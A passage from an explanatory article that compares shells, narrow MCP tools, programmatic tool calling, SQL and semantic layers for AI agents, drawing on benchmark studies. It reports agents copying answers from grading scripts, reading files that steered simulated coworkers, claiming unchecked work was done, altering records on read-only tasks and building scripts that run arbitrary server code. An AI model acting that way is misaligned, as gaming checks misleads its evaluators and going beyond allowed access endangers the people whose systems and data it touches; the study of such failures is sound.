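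On-demand loading adds a step, and the model can't use a tool that the search fails to find. Carey objects that somebody has to maintain and test the search function. Anthropic considers ordinary tool calling a better fit for agents with fewer than ten tools, which would include the shop's support agent. For large catalogues, though, *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* concludes that on-demand loading removes MCP's main cost disadvantage against command-line programs. That seems right for tool descriptions. Command-line programs also save context by printing their instructions only when the agent asks for help.

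### Programmatic tool calling in place of a shell

The cost of results is a good reason to let the model write code, but the code doesn't have to run in a shell. With Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, the shop's agent could handle the late orders by writing this:

```
for id in await list_orders("2026-09-01", "2026-09-30"):
    order = await get_order(id)
    if order["delivered"] - order["promised"] > timedelta(days=7):
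        await refund_shipping(id)
        print(id)
```

The program runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Each time it calls one of the shop's functions, it pauses, and Anthropic sends the request to the shop's software. That software runs the function, with all its usual checks, and sends back the result so the program can continue. The model only has to write the program and read the 12 order numbers it prints.

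The developer decides which tools a program may call. In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, each tool has a setting that guides Claude to call it directly, from a program, or either way, and each request carries a label showing where it came from. The shop could let programs look up orders but accept refunds only as direct calls, which a supervisor can approve. However, a catalogue restricts programs only as much as the functions in it do, and the main example in Anthropic's documentation is a function that runs any SQL query.

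Keeping results away from the model can also do harm. If a customer wrote on an order that the delay was their own fault, a program that only compares dates would still refund the shipping. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls when each result needs fresh judgment from the model or the work needs approval. The context also keeps growing, although *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes context use as constant even as the workflow becomes more complex. Every program the model writes and everything the program prints still enters the conversation, so a program that prints all 400 records saves very little context.

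The options differ in which cost they reduce and in what they allow the model to run:

| Interface | Tool descriptions | Intermediate results | What the model's code can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | Model reads all of them | Model reads all of them | No code |
| Direct calls with tool search | Model reads a few | Model reads all of them | No code |
| Programmatic calling with tool search | Model reads a few | Stay in the program | Call the catalogue |
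| Shell | Model reads help text when needed | Stay in files or pass between programs | Run any command |

A shell takes up only a little less context than programmatic tool calling, because a model already knows how to use common programs such as `grep` and needs no description of them. In the tests in *Is Bash All You Need?*, programmatic tool calling used fewer tokens than direct calls but cost more than a shell alone. The study recommends programmatic tool calling where security or compliance rules restrict agents to an approved catalogue.

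### The overhead of running generated code

Anthropic cautioned in its November 2025 proposal that model-written code needs a secure place to run, with sandboxing, resource limits, and monitoring. Direct tool calls avoid that work and the security questions that come with it, so Anthropic advises developers to weigh the savings against the cost of building and operating such a system.

Anthropic's documentation describes three ways to run the code. A developer can run it inside the existing application, which is the least work but means running untrusted code without a sandbox. Building a sandbox is safer, but Anthropic calls that option complex to build and maintain. Letting Anthropic run the code removes most of the work, but Anthropic keeps data from the sandbox for up to 30 days, and the feature is not eligible for use under HIPAA, the American medical privacy law. The feature also can't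 call tools that come through Anthropic's own MCP connector, even though the original proposal was about MCP tools. Cloudflare's documentation for Code Mode, updated in June 2026, still labels it experimental and recommends direct calls for simple tasks with a small, fixed set of tools.

Starting a sandbox and writing a program also use time and tokens, and on a short task they may use more than they save. On a customer-service benchmark where the agent made only one or two calls per turn, Anthropic found that programmatic tool calling cost about 8% more and left the scores unchanged.

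## The argument from models' training on code and shell commands

Upkeep and token costs would count against narrow tools even if models used them perfectly. Many developers also believe that models use narrow tools less well than a shell, because of what the models saw in training. Step by step, the reasoning goes:

1. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, exposes a model to a great deal of code and many shell commands.
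2. It exposes the model to very few structured tool calls.
3. A model works best in the forms it has seen most.
4. A model will therefore do better work through a shell or a code interpreter than through narrow tools.

Varda and Pai make a similar argument for Code Mode. A model has read code from millions of open-source projects, but it learns to make tool calls only from synthetic examples, probably constructed by its own developer. They compare a model that has to work through tool calls to Shakespeare trying to write a play in Mandarin after a month of lessons. They add that designers of MCP servers have to simplify their tools so that models can use them, yet models seem to handle the full, complex interfaces when they write code to call them.

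Varda and Pai publish no measurements to support the training explanation. They first offer it with a "perhaps" but sound more certain later, when they call the answer "simple". They also use it to recommend TypeScript programs over a fixed catalogue of tools, which is very different from recommending a shell.

The Mandarin comparison probably exaggerates the difference between tool calls and code. A call such as `refund_shipping(order_id="A-1042")` looks much like a line of Python, and Varda and Pai themselves describe writing code and calling tools as "almost the same thing". Calling a tool may be closer to asking Shakespeare to write in English on an unfamiliar form. An agent with a shell also requests each command through a structured call, to a tool named `bash`, but nearly everything inside that call is in a language the model already knows.

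### How much shell code models read

The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their training data, so the best evidence comes from open collections. *StarCoder* (2023) and *CodeGeeX* (2023) each describe an early coding model and break down its training data by programming language. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger successor to the StarCoder data, drawn from a public archive of source code. *Olmix* (2026), a paper on choosing mixtures of training data, gives token counts for Stack-Edu, another open collection of code.

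| Source | Amount of shell code | Shell's share | Python's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StarCoder* | 3.1 GB | 0.4% | 7.9% |
| *CodeGeeX* | 2.7 billion tokens | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| Lozhkov and colleagues | 13.5 GB | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| *Olmix* | 2.5 billion tokens | 1.9% | 13.2% |

The last two pairs of shares follow from the published sizes, across 32 popular languages and 15 languages respectively.

Shell code is a small part of every collection, but modern corpora are so large that this is still a lot of text. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling family of open models, describes 2.7 trillion tokens of source code in 660 programming languages. If only 1% of that were shell, it would come to 27 billion tokens. These figures also leave out commands in other kinds of file, such as the installation instructions in a project's README. Lozhkov and colleagues' data contains 18 times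 as much Markdown, the usual format for READMEs, as shell code. The first premise is therefore true, at least in absolute terms.

The same figures weaken the third premise. They show 7 to 20 times as much Python as shell code, so if exposure alone decided how well a model works in a language, developers should prefer a Python interpreter to bash. TypeScript has no consistent lead over shell. Lozhkov and colleagues report 3.6 times as much TypeScript as shell, Olmix lists almost equal amounts, and CodeGeeX has less than half as much.

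Developers also partly decide how much of each language a model sees in training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the open model's developers trained very small models on different mixtures of data and used the results to set the proportions, including the share of each programming language. A developer who wanted a model to know more shell could raise shell's share of the training data.

### Whether the training text contains shell transcripts

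It is tempting to describe all of this as "shell transcripts", but a transcript records what somebody typed, what the computer printed, and what the person typed next. Most of the shell-related text in a corpus is something else:

| Kind of text | What a model can learn from it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | How to combine commands | The output, and what the author did when something failed |
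| Manuals and help pages | What each option does | A real problem to solve |
| Forum answers | Which command fits a problem or an error message | More than one or two steps |
| Build logs | What output and errors look like | Decisions, since a fixed recipe usually chose the commands |
| Recorded terminal sessions | How each result leads to the next command | Nothing important, but they are rare |

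The bash command for the shop's late orders doesn't show what to do if the connection drops after the sixth refund. A transcript of the same job might show the error, a check of which refunds had gone through, and a second command for the remaining six. An agent needs the kind of knowledge in the transcript because it has to react to results that nobody could have known when writing the original command.

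Common filtering steps also remove some output that a model might have learned from. Lozhkov and colleagues drop files their software identifies as auto-generated. They keep plain-text files only if the name suggests something like a README or a list of requirements, which would exclude most saved logs. They also cut the middle out of long comments in GitHub issues, where people often paste error output, but keep the last 20 lines. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly licensed text, reports removing files of Python error traces as non-informative.

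Public recordings of real sessions exist. *TerminalWorld* (2026) collected 80,870 from asciinema, a website for sharing terminal recordings, and kept 9,492 after filtering. *Neural Computers* (2026) used about 1,100 hours of recordings from the same site. Even if each of the 80,870 recordings contained 10,000 tokens, a generous guess, they would total about 0.8 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the Ling source code. Tutorials and forum posts contain fragments of other sessions, so the true amount is higher, but still clearly a small fraction of what models read. "Scripts and instructions about commands" would be a more accurate description of this training data than "shell transcripts".

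### Examples that developers manufacture

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), the report on a model built for command-line agents, describes suitable trajectories (complete records of an agent's runs, including its actions and their results) as scarce and concentrated in a limited set of tasks. The model's developers therefore let an agent work on software projects inside containers and kept the valid, complete runs as training data. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) takes a similar approach, on the grounds that other data lacks the loop in which a programmer edits code, runs the tests and revises.

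Both projects use these records in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and the final training on chosen tasks (post-training). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training data for terminal work built from human discussions, manual pages and program help text. Such data is appealing partly because a forum question with an accepted answer supplies a reference for grading, or a problem whose solution a sandbox can check automatically.

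Synthetic data also weakens the second premise. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) continues pretraining a model on synthetic records of agents writing whole software projects, including their tool calls. The model learns to predict the agent's reasoning and actions but not the tools' outputs. Structured tool calls are still rare in text that people wrote for each other, but developers can generate more of them for training.

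Open models get much better at terminal work when they are trained on it. Several projects have shown this with Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent completes in a terminal. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that further training on synthetic terminal tasks raised Qwen3-32B's score from zero to 60% on data querying, from zero to 50% on model training, and from 5% to 31.7% on software engineering. Some categories are small (software engineering has 24 tasks), so the exact gains should be read with some caution. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports a sevenfold increase in the same model's overall score, to 24.3%, after training on 15,300 trajectories. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) more than quadrupled the pass rates of a 4-billion-parameter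 and a 32-billion-parameter model.

Qwen3-32B's pretraining included a great deal of code, yet the model still failed almost every task. Pretraining alone evidently doesn't produce a competent terminal agent, at least at this size. But 15,300 examples is very few compared with a pretraining corpus, so the model must have acquired most of the necessary ability in pretraining and learned from the examples how to apply it. This supports the argument, though the support would be stronger if somebody had shown that the same number of narrow-tool examples helps less. These projects trained only for the terminal.

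### Tools with fixed schemas

The companies behind the leading models also train them on specific tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* lists five tools for which Anthropic publishes the schema (the tool's name and parameters) and the developer's own software carries out the actions. They cover shell commands, text editing, memory, and control of a desktop or a browser. Anthropic calls these schemas "trained-in" because it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly these tools. It claims that Claude uses them more reliably, and handles errors better, than it would with a developer's own equivalents.

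A developer who uses the shell tool doesn't even need to describe it. In Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the whole definition is a type and a name:

```
{ "type": "bash_20250124", "name": "bash" }
```

The number is a date. According to Anthropic's *Tool reference*, the company releases a new version when a tool's behaviour, schema or range of supported models changes, and keeps the older versions available.

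OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers who build their own harness, says the model learned primarily with a dedicated terminal tool. The guide doesn't specify how much of that training was imitation of good examples and how much was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Terminal work suits reinforcement learning well because a test can often check the final state of the files without a human judge.

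According to OpenAI, the shell tool works better when the model writes the command as a single string than as a list of separate parts. Familiarity with one particular tool format explains this better than knowledge of bash from pretraining, since the commands are the same either way. OpenAI also recommends cutting long results to 10,000 tokens by removing the middle, so that they resemble what the model saw in training. OpenAI also describes GPT-5.3-Codex as much better than before in PowerShell, the Windows counterpart of bash. PowerShell is even rarer than bash in the open collections (0.15% of the StarCoder data), so targeted training seems a more likely cause than a sudden increase in public PowerShell code.

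Post-training also works for narrow tools. Anthropic's text editor tool has a fixed set of operations, such as viewing a file or replacing text, and Anthropic trains Claude on it as it does on bash. OpenAI recommends its `apply_patch` tool for editing files because it trained the model to excel at that format, and its current documentation still presents the tool, with GPT-6 Astra in the examples. Neither tool can run a program, so the benefit of training a model on a tool's schema doesn't depend on the tool being general.

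A model's familiarity with the terminal can even help it use narrower tools. OpenAI reports that dedicated tools such as `list_dir` generally work well in place of terminal commands, and work best when their names, arguments and output stay close to those of the original command. In one case, OpenAI added a tool that runs only git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, and told the model to run git only through that tool. The model then stopped running git through the terminal altogether. The default prompt in OpenAI's guide also includes an instruction to avoid the raw terminal whenever a dedicated tool exists, much as Claude Code's prompt does.

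Familiarity also has a drawback. OpenAI warns that the model may not have been post-trained on tools such as semantic search, which finds text by meaning, and that developers should expect to do more tuning for them. It suggests making the results look different from ordinary text search results so that the model doesn't revert to its usual behavior.

The shop's `refund_shipping` is at the greatest disadvantage here, since no lab has trained a model on it. How much this matters depends on the function. A model has little room for error with `refund_shipping`, which takes one parameter, but it might have a lot of trouble with a complicated booking tool that takes 20.

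### How developers and laboratories reinforce each other

The advantage of the shell can grow through feedback:

1. Models handle shell commands fairly well, so developers give their agents a shell.
2. Laboratories want to improve the products that people build on their models, so they train the next models on shell work.
3. The new models are better with a shell, and especially with the laboratory's own version of it.
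4. More developers choose that tool, and some drop the tools they had written themselves.

A tutorial on the programming site mathspp illustrates the fourth step. Readers who have already built a coding agent replace their four functions for reading and editing files with Anthropic's text editor, and their own bash tool with Anthropic's. The tutorial explains that Anthropic trains its models on these tools' schemas, so the agent will make better calls more consistently.

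The evidence for the second step is thinner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, it said it had worked closely with startups including Cursor, Cognition and Warp on the model's coding, and it introduced its shell and `apply_patch` tools in the same announcement. That fits the feedback explanation but doesn't prove it. Coding agents are profitable and terminal tasks are easy to check automatically, so the laboratories would have good reasons to train on shells even if outside developers had never asked for it.

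A laboratory gets more from training on a shared tool such as bash, even if most calls go to other tools. Bash works in much the same way for thousands of customers, so training on it helps all of them at once, while training on a developer's own `refund_shipping` tool would help one shop. This resolves an apparent conflict between the feedback story and Anthropic's documentation, which says that the vast majority of tool use involves tools that developers define themselves. A laboratory that simply trained on the most common use would concentrate on those tools.

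The shell's advantage therefore results at least partly from the laboratories' choices. They could train models on a wide variety of invented tool catalogues, so that models get better at using any well-described function, or agree with software companies on standard narrow tools for common jobs like refunds and calendar bookings. A developer who has to ship an agent this month can't wait for that and should use whatever works best with the current model. But the training argument applies to current models, and a laboratory could change its conclusion with the next release, so it gives no reason to think that narrow tools must always be worse.

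### Fluent commands and completed tasks

A model that knows how to write commands can also still fail at the task. Asked for "last month's orders", it can write an error-free query that filters by order date when the manager meant delivery date. The model can't learn which date this manager meant from the shell code in its training data.

In the Braintrust test, which Ankur Goyal describes in Vercel's *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, an agent chained shell commands in sophisticated ways but was initially right far less often than one that wrote SQL. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, by contrast, shell agents completed much more of the work than agents with narrow tools, although calls to narrow tools succeeded about as often as shell commands (93.3% against 92.1% on one benchmark). If narrow tools did worse mainly because their format was unfamiliar, more of those calls should have failed.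 A call can succeed and still be a poor choice, so this doesn't rule out the training explanation, but it is a reason to look for another.

The most obvious other explanation is that a shell can combine operations, as in the single command that handled all the shop's late orders. A shell could do this even if no model had ever seen bash before. Most comparisons between bash and narrow tools don't separate the two explanations, because the shell is more familiar to the model and also lets it do more in each step.

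### An experiment to separate familiarity from combination

An experimenter could vary the two separately by giving the same model the same tasks through four interfaces:

- **Ordinary bash**, with everything it normally allows.
- **Bash limited to one command per call.** The harness rejects pipes, loops and scripts, along with programs such as `xargs` and Python that can run other commands or code. The model also can't save output to a file for a later command to use.
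- **An invented shell** that can do everything bash can, but with made-up names, symbols and error messages. The harness translates each command into real bash before running it.
- **The invented shell limited to one command per call**, which is close to a set of unfamiliar narrow tools.

All four would use the same sandbox and the same permissions. The model would also get a manual of about the same length each time, so that the invented shells aren't at a disadvantage merely because nobody explained them. Suppose the success rates came out like this (the numbers are made up):

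| | Can combine commands | One command per call |
|---|---|---|
| Real bash | 70% | 52% |
| Invented shell | 64% | 46% |

Familiarity would then add 6 percentage points, the difference between the two rows, and the ability to combine commands would add 18, the difference between the two columns. In that case, a developer could get most of the benefit from programs built from a fixed catalogue, without a shell. If the numbers were reversed, the training argument would be much stronger. The effects might also interact. Combining commands may help only when the model knows the language well, in which case allowing it in the invented shell would help little.

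The experimenter would need to check that the invented shell really is unfamiliar to the model. *IQuest-Q1* uses a measure that would help, called bits per byte:

```
bits per byte = -log2(probability the model gives the text)
                / length of the text in bytes
```

A model that gives a 40-byte command a probability of 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million, scores 20 / 40 = 0.5 bits per byte. A lower score means the text is more predictable to the model. Successful runs should score clearly higher in the invented shell than in real bash. If they don't, the made-up names haven't made the language unfamiliar enough.

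A second stage could test whether the laboratories' training choices explain the gap. The experimenter would train one copy of an open model on 15,000 successful runs with bash, and another copy on the same number of successful runs of the same tasks with narrow tools. Each copy would then attempt new tasks through its own interface. If they performed equally well, the shell's usual advantage would come largely from what laboratories choose to train on. The narrow-tool copy should also be tested on tools it has never seen, since most developers need a model that can use functions like `refund_shipping` from a description alone.

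## Experiments comparing shells, SQL and narrow tools

Published experiments compare whole interfaces on the same tasks, which is close to the choice a developer has to make. A shell does much better than narrow tools in office work that involves several applications. SQL does better than a shell on questions about structured data, and agreed business definitions make SQL more accurate still. These results depend on how each experiment was set up, because the interface that did worse often lacked something a developer could have supplied.

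### Five interfaces for office work

*Is Bash All You Need?*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, is the most direct comparison. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks through five interfaces: narrow tools, narrow tools plus bash, bash alone, bash with a folder where the agent could save tools for later tasks, and programmatic tool calling. The task text, basic instructions and stopping rules were the same for all five.

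The tasks came from two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with a chat system, a file store, a code repository, a project tracker, and 17 coworkers simulated by GPT-5. In one task, the agent has to screen CVs from the file store against hiring requirements in the chat system. The researchers used 174 tasks from this benchmark, and scripts scored each one by the checkpoints the agent reached. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company in a spreadsheet. A language model graded the agent's work on these tasks against a list of criteria.

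| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | 44.9% (38.7–51.0) | 45.3% (39.3–51.3) | 41.1% (37.4–44.8) | 39.8% (36.1–43.4) |
| Narrow tools and bash | 67.2% (61.3–73.0) | 66.3% (60.3–72.2) | 47.2% (43.5–50.8) | 45.5% (41.8–49.3) |
| Bash alone | 69.4% (63.7–74.9) | 67.1% (61.4–72.7) | 48.5% (44.9–52.2) | 44.6% (40.8–48.3) |
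| Bash and saved tools | 67.1% (61.2–72.7) | 66.4% (61.0–71.8) | 46.9% (43.3–50.7) | 45.9% (42.2–49.7) |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9% (46.8–59.1) | 45.1% (39.2–51.2) | 40.1% (36.5–43.7) | 37.8% (34.2–41.5) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far a score might move with a different sample of similar tasks.

Bash alone beat narrow tools by 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points on TheAgentCompany and by 4.8 to 7.4 on APEX-Agents, while using 19% to 72% fewer tokens. Some of the APEX-Agents intervals overlap, but every agent attempted the same tasks, so the researchers could also compare results task by task. In that comparison, bash's average advantage was 6.2 points, with an interval of 3.6 to 8.7, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. However, across the 960 APEX-Agents pairs of task and model, bash did better on 220, worse on 144 and equally well on the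 rest. On TheAgentCompany, it did better on 161 of 348 pairs and worse on only 15.

Adding narrow tools to bash didn't detectably raise scores on either benchmark. It increased Opus 4.8's token use on TheAgentCompany from 264,000 to 569,000 per task. Letting agents save their own tools didn't raise scores either, although the agents reused many of those tools. Bash was always cheaper than narrow tools, but it was sometimes slower. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.6 minutes per task on TheAgentCompany with bash and 1.8 with narrow tools. Even the best agents fully completed only about half the tasks on TheAgentCompany and 30% on APEX-Agents.

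### What the narrow-tool agents lacked

TheAgentCompany comes without any narrow tools, so the researchers wrote 60, 54 for the company's services and six for files. They say the catalogue covers the operations relevant to the tasks, but not everything a shell can reach. The file tools can list folders, read files and write text, spreadsheets, documents and presentations, but none of the 60 tools runs a program.

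An agent with only these tools could therefore write code but not test it, which probably helps explain why the gap between the interfaces was widest in software engineering. The narrow-tool agents failed mostly because they submitted incomplete work or had access problems, which is also consistent with a catalogue that lacked necessary tools. A developer who wanted to keep narrow tools could add `run_tests(project)`, but the study did not test this.

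APEX-Agents is a better test in this respect because its 20 narrow tools came with the benchmark. The gap may be smaller there partly because the tools suit the tasks better. The type of work may also contribute, since agents mostly failed by leaving out requirements, misapplying professional rules or getting numbers and formats wrong, whichever interface they used. In corporate law, agents scored about the same with all five interfaces.

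Programmatic tool calling helps separate the benefit of combining tools from the benefit of going outside the catalogue, because a program can do only the first. Compared with direct calls, it scored 3.5 points higher on TheAgentCompany (interval 0.8 to 6.2) and 1.5 points lower on APEX-Agents (interval −3.9 to 0.9, so possibly no difference). If combining operations were the shell's main advantage, programs over the same catalogue should have closed more of the gap with the shell.

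The result counts against this implementation of programmatic tool calling more than against the approach in general. Only 65.2% of the programs reported success on TheAgentCompany, compared with 92.1% of shell calls. A model can still complete the task after a program fails, by reading the error and trying again, but the researchers suggest that models may struggle to coordinate calls and handle failures inside a program. The researchers also built their own restricted Python environment for these programs, so Anthropic's or OpenAI's version might do better. The programs typically made only about two tool calls each, so much of the possible benefit of loops remains untested.

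### Limits on the shell and unmeasured harm

The shell in APEX-Agents blocked access to parts of the file system, removed environment variables (which often contain access keys), and limited how long commands could run. The results therefore support giving an agent a restricted shell in a test environment, which is close to what *Is Bash All You Need?* recommends. They don't show that a shell on an employee's laptop would be worth the risk.

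During the development of TheAgentCompany, agents with a shell also took shortcuts. Some took answers from the grading scripts in the benchmark's public repository. Others read the files that controlled the simulated coworkers instead of contacting the coworkers. The researchers blocked the repository and encrypted the coworker files before the runs they reported, so these shortcuts did not inflate the scores. The narrow tools did not allow such shortcuts. A similar shortcut in a real company might be an agent reading a manager's mailbox instead of asking the manager a question.

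The study did not measure harmful side effects. Its scores measure how much of the requested work the agent completed, so an agent that reached every checkpoint but also deleted an unrelated file could still get a full score. The failure analysis would miss that case too, because it covers only tasks with less than a full score. In that analysis, shell agents on TheAgentCompany most often failed by declaring the work finished without checking it.

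### A test with one flexible tool and no shell

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company ServiceNow, tested the catalogue objection more directly. It used 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow's own, GitLab, and ERPNext, an open-source system for running a company. One group of agents used publicly available MCP servers with 83, 81 and 7 tools respectively. Another group used a terminal to send requests to each platform's API. Across four models, the terminal agents scored 35 to 40 percentage points higher than the MCP agents.

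Much of that gap came from tasks the narrow tools could not do. The server had no suitable tool for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, such as ordering an item from the company's catalogue. When Bechard and colleagues kept only the 444 tasks that every interface could handle in principle, the gap fell to between 15 and 22 points. Many of the remaining failures came from tools that supported the right operation but lacked a field the task needed. A tool for creating an incident report might accept a handful of fields, while the underlying interface accepted dozens.

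They then built an agent with a single tool, `api_call(method, path, body, query)`. The agent could send any request to the platform but had no shell or file system.

| Model | Narrow tools | Terminal | `api_call` only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 per task | 72.7%, $0.56 | 73.5%, $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 per task | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.2%, $0.25 |

The single tool performed as well as the terminal at about a quarter of the cost or less. On these tasks, the agents needed access to the whole programming interface but gained almost nothing more from the shell. This experiment is the best evidence that when agents do better with bash, the reason can be the wider access it gives them rather than the shell itself.

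But `api_call` is not a narrow tool. Like raw SQL, it accepts any request, and only the account's permissions limit what it does. It is also less suited to bulk work than a shell. A shell can update 50 records in one loop, while an agent with `api_call` has to request each update separately, and every response enters its context. Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks rarely required bulk work. A developer could combine the benefits of both tools by letting the model write a program that calls `api_call`, which is essentially what Cloudflare's `execute()` provides.

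A few broad tools can also do fairly well, because the number of tools matters less than whether they are designed to cover the work. The ERPNext server offered only seven, but they could create, read and update any kind of record. The terminal's lead there was 7 to 12 points, compared with 58 to 64 on ServiceNow, where the agents had 83 tools.

### Commands and tool calls with the same capabilities

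If reach explains most of the shell's advantage, the advantage should shrink when both interfaces can do the same things. Shi, Pang and Li (2026) tested this in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, using six models in simulations of a household, an online shop and a science laboratory. They presented the same actions either as MCP tools with typed arguments or as text commands, and the same software carried out both.

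Of the 18 combinations of model and environment, text commands scored higher in ten and MCP tools in eight. Some gaps were very large, such as Qwen3-14B's 36.6-point advantage with text commands in the household environment. In the online shop, the same model scored 4.9 points higher with MCP tools. A developer can't safely choose either form without testing it on the model in question.

This is only a partial test of the training argument. The commands were specific to the simulated environments, so the models couldn't use what they knew about `grep` or `curl`. Most of the models were also much weaker than those in the Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon study. Shi and colleagues show that command-style notation alone gives no reliable advantage.

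The choice of harness can affect token use more than the choice of interface. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares seven harnesses on one software task. A model listed as "terra" always completed the task through the command line, but used about 11,000 tokens in Pi and 138,000 in OpenCode. A developer who switches to a shell to save tokens could lose the saving by choosing a different harness.

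### Unrequested changes and repeated tasks

Bechard and colleagues also examined every request that could change a record, to look for some of the side effects that the other office-work study left out. On tasks that only asked for information, the terminal agents tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs and the narrow-tool agents in 2 of 466. One task asked the agent to read the token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token instead, which could have cut off anyone still using the old one.

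Duplicates were rare too. On 200 runs that each called for one new record, the terminal agents created a duplicate twice and the narrow-tool agents never did. One of those two runs still counted as a success because the grading script only checked that a matching record existed. These numbers are too small to compare risk reliably, and each mistake affected only one record in a test system.

The platforms themselves rejected 31% of the changes that terminal agents attempted, compared with 2% for narrow-tool agents. A platform with good checks can therefore block some of the bad requests that checks inside narrow tools would otherwise block, but the shop's own database might have no such checks.

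Even with the narrow catalogue, agents on 12 ServiceNow tasks used one of the tools to create a script that could run any code on the server with the account's rights. Bechard and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on limiting those rights. They consider a list of permitted shell commands a weak defence, because one permitted `curl` command can reach the whole API.

The average scores also make all of these agents look more dependable than they are on recurring work. ServiceNow's benchmark has ten variants of each task type, with different records and values. With Opus 4.6, the terminal agents succeeded on about 79% of the individual tasks but got all ten variants right for only 41% of the task types. The narrow-tool agents never got all ten variants of a task type right, with any model. A company that wants to automate a weekly job still needs somebody to check the results,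 even if it uses a terminal agent.

### SQL, bash and file tools on GitHub issues

Interfaces that can reach many systems have an advantage in office work, but Braintrust's January 2026 test, published by Vercel, gave a very different result for questions about one body of structured data. The agents answered questions about GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed code changes). A simple question was how many open issues mentioned "security", and a harder one was which bugs one person had reported and another had later claimed to fix.

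The first agent queried a SQLite database. The second used shell commands on the same data stored as JSON files, and the third had only basic tools for searching and reading those files. According to the experiment links, the model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Agent | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Basic file tools | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |
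| Bash | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |

SQL won on every measure, and bash was less accurate than the two simple file tools. These were only the first results, however, and Braintrust and Vercel found several problems when they examined the runs:

- Some commands that should have taken milliseconds timed out after ten seconds, because the shell was checking the details of 68,000 files.
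- The bash agent did not know how the JSON files were organised. Explaining the structure helped, but not enough to close the gap.
- Five questions were ambiguous or had wrong expected answers. In some cases, the bash agent had found valid results that were missing from the answer key.
- An error in loading the data had put some counts off by one.

The file checks were slow partly because of a fault in the shell the agent used, just-bash, which is Vercel's reimplementation of bash. Vercel improved it after the test, so the original 401 seconds is a poor guide to how long ordinary bash would take. After the corrections, according to Vercel, the gap "narrowed considerably", but the post gives no new percentages. The figures in the table are therefore out of date, and 52.7% is not a reliable measure of bash's accuracy on structured data.

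The test compared ways of storing data as well as interfaces, so SQL would probably keep some advantage even with a perfect shell. In a database, the information is already in tables with named columns, and the database engine does the counting and matching. The bash agent had to work out the structure of the files and then write its own program to count and match records. For the shop, a SQL agent could run one query on the order table, while a bash agent would have to search a folder with one file per order.

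The team then gave an agent both bash and the SQLite database. The agent typically ran a query and then searched the files to check the answer. It consistently scored 100%, while the SQL-only agent occasionally made mistakes in later runs. It used about twice as many tokens as SQL alone, or roughly 310,000 per question based on the original figures, which is less than a third of what bash alone used. Vercel's small comparison of its own data agent also suggests that combining the two helps, since the successful version used bash to read documentation and SQL to fetch the data.

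Checking against the files can catch a faulty query, but not a misunderstanding that affects both the query and the check, such as using the wrong date for "last month's orders".

### Free SQL and a semantic layer

A semantic layer addresses this kind of ambiguity by defining terms in advance. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, the model only has to match a question to the layer's metrics, groupings and permitted joins, and software then produces the SQL.

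The result is a narrow data tool like the shop's `get_metric(metric, group_by, filters)`. To find late orders by carrier, the model would pass `late_orders` as the metric and `carrier` as the grouping. It would not have to define "late" or work out how to join the order table to the carrier table.

*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) compared this approach with free SQL. Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells the semantic layer they tested. They asked each model 11 questions about a fictional insurance company, 20 times each. For free SQL, they gave the model the full database schema, which they admit would be impractical for a much larger database.

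The published headline figures are 98.2% to 100% accuracy for the semantic layer and 84.1% to 90.0% for free SQL, both from the second round of the experiment. In the first round, which used the original tables, dbt's layer could not express the joins that three of the questions needed, so an employee's AI model added three prepared tables before the second. Each cell below gives the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and GPT-5.3 Codex second.

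| Questions and data | Free SQL | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 questions the layer could express, original tables | 62.5% / 51.2% | 100% / 100% |
| 3 questions it could not express, original tables | 70.0% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| All 11, original tables | 64.5% / 64.5% | 72.7% / 72.7% |
| All 11, with three added tables | 90.0% / 84.1% | 98.2% / 100% |

The added tables raised free SQL's score by 25.5 points with one model and 19.6 with the other. Both gains were larger than the difference between the two methods in either round. A company that gets poor queries on untidy data should probably tidy the data first, whichever interface it prefers.

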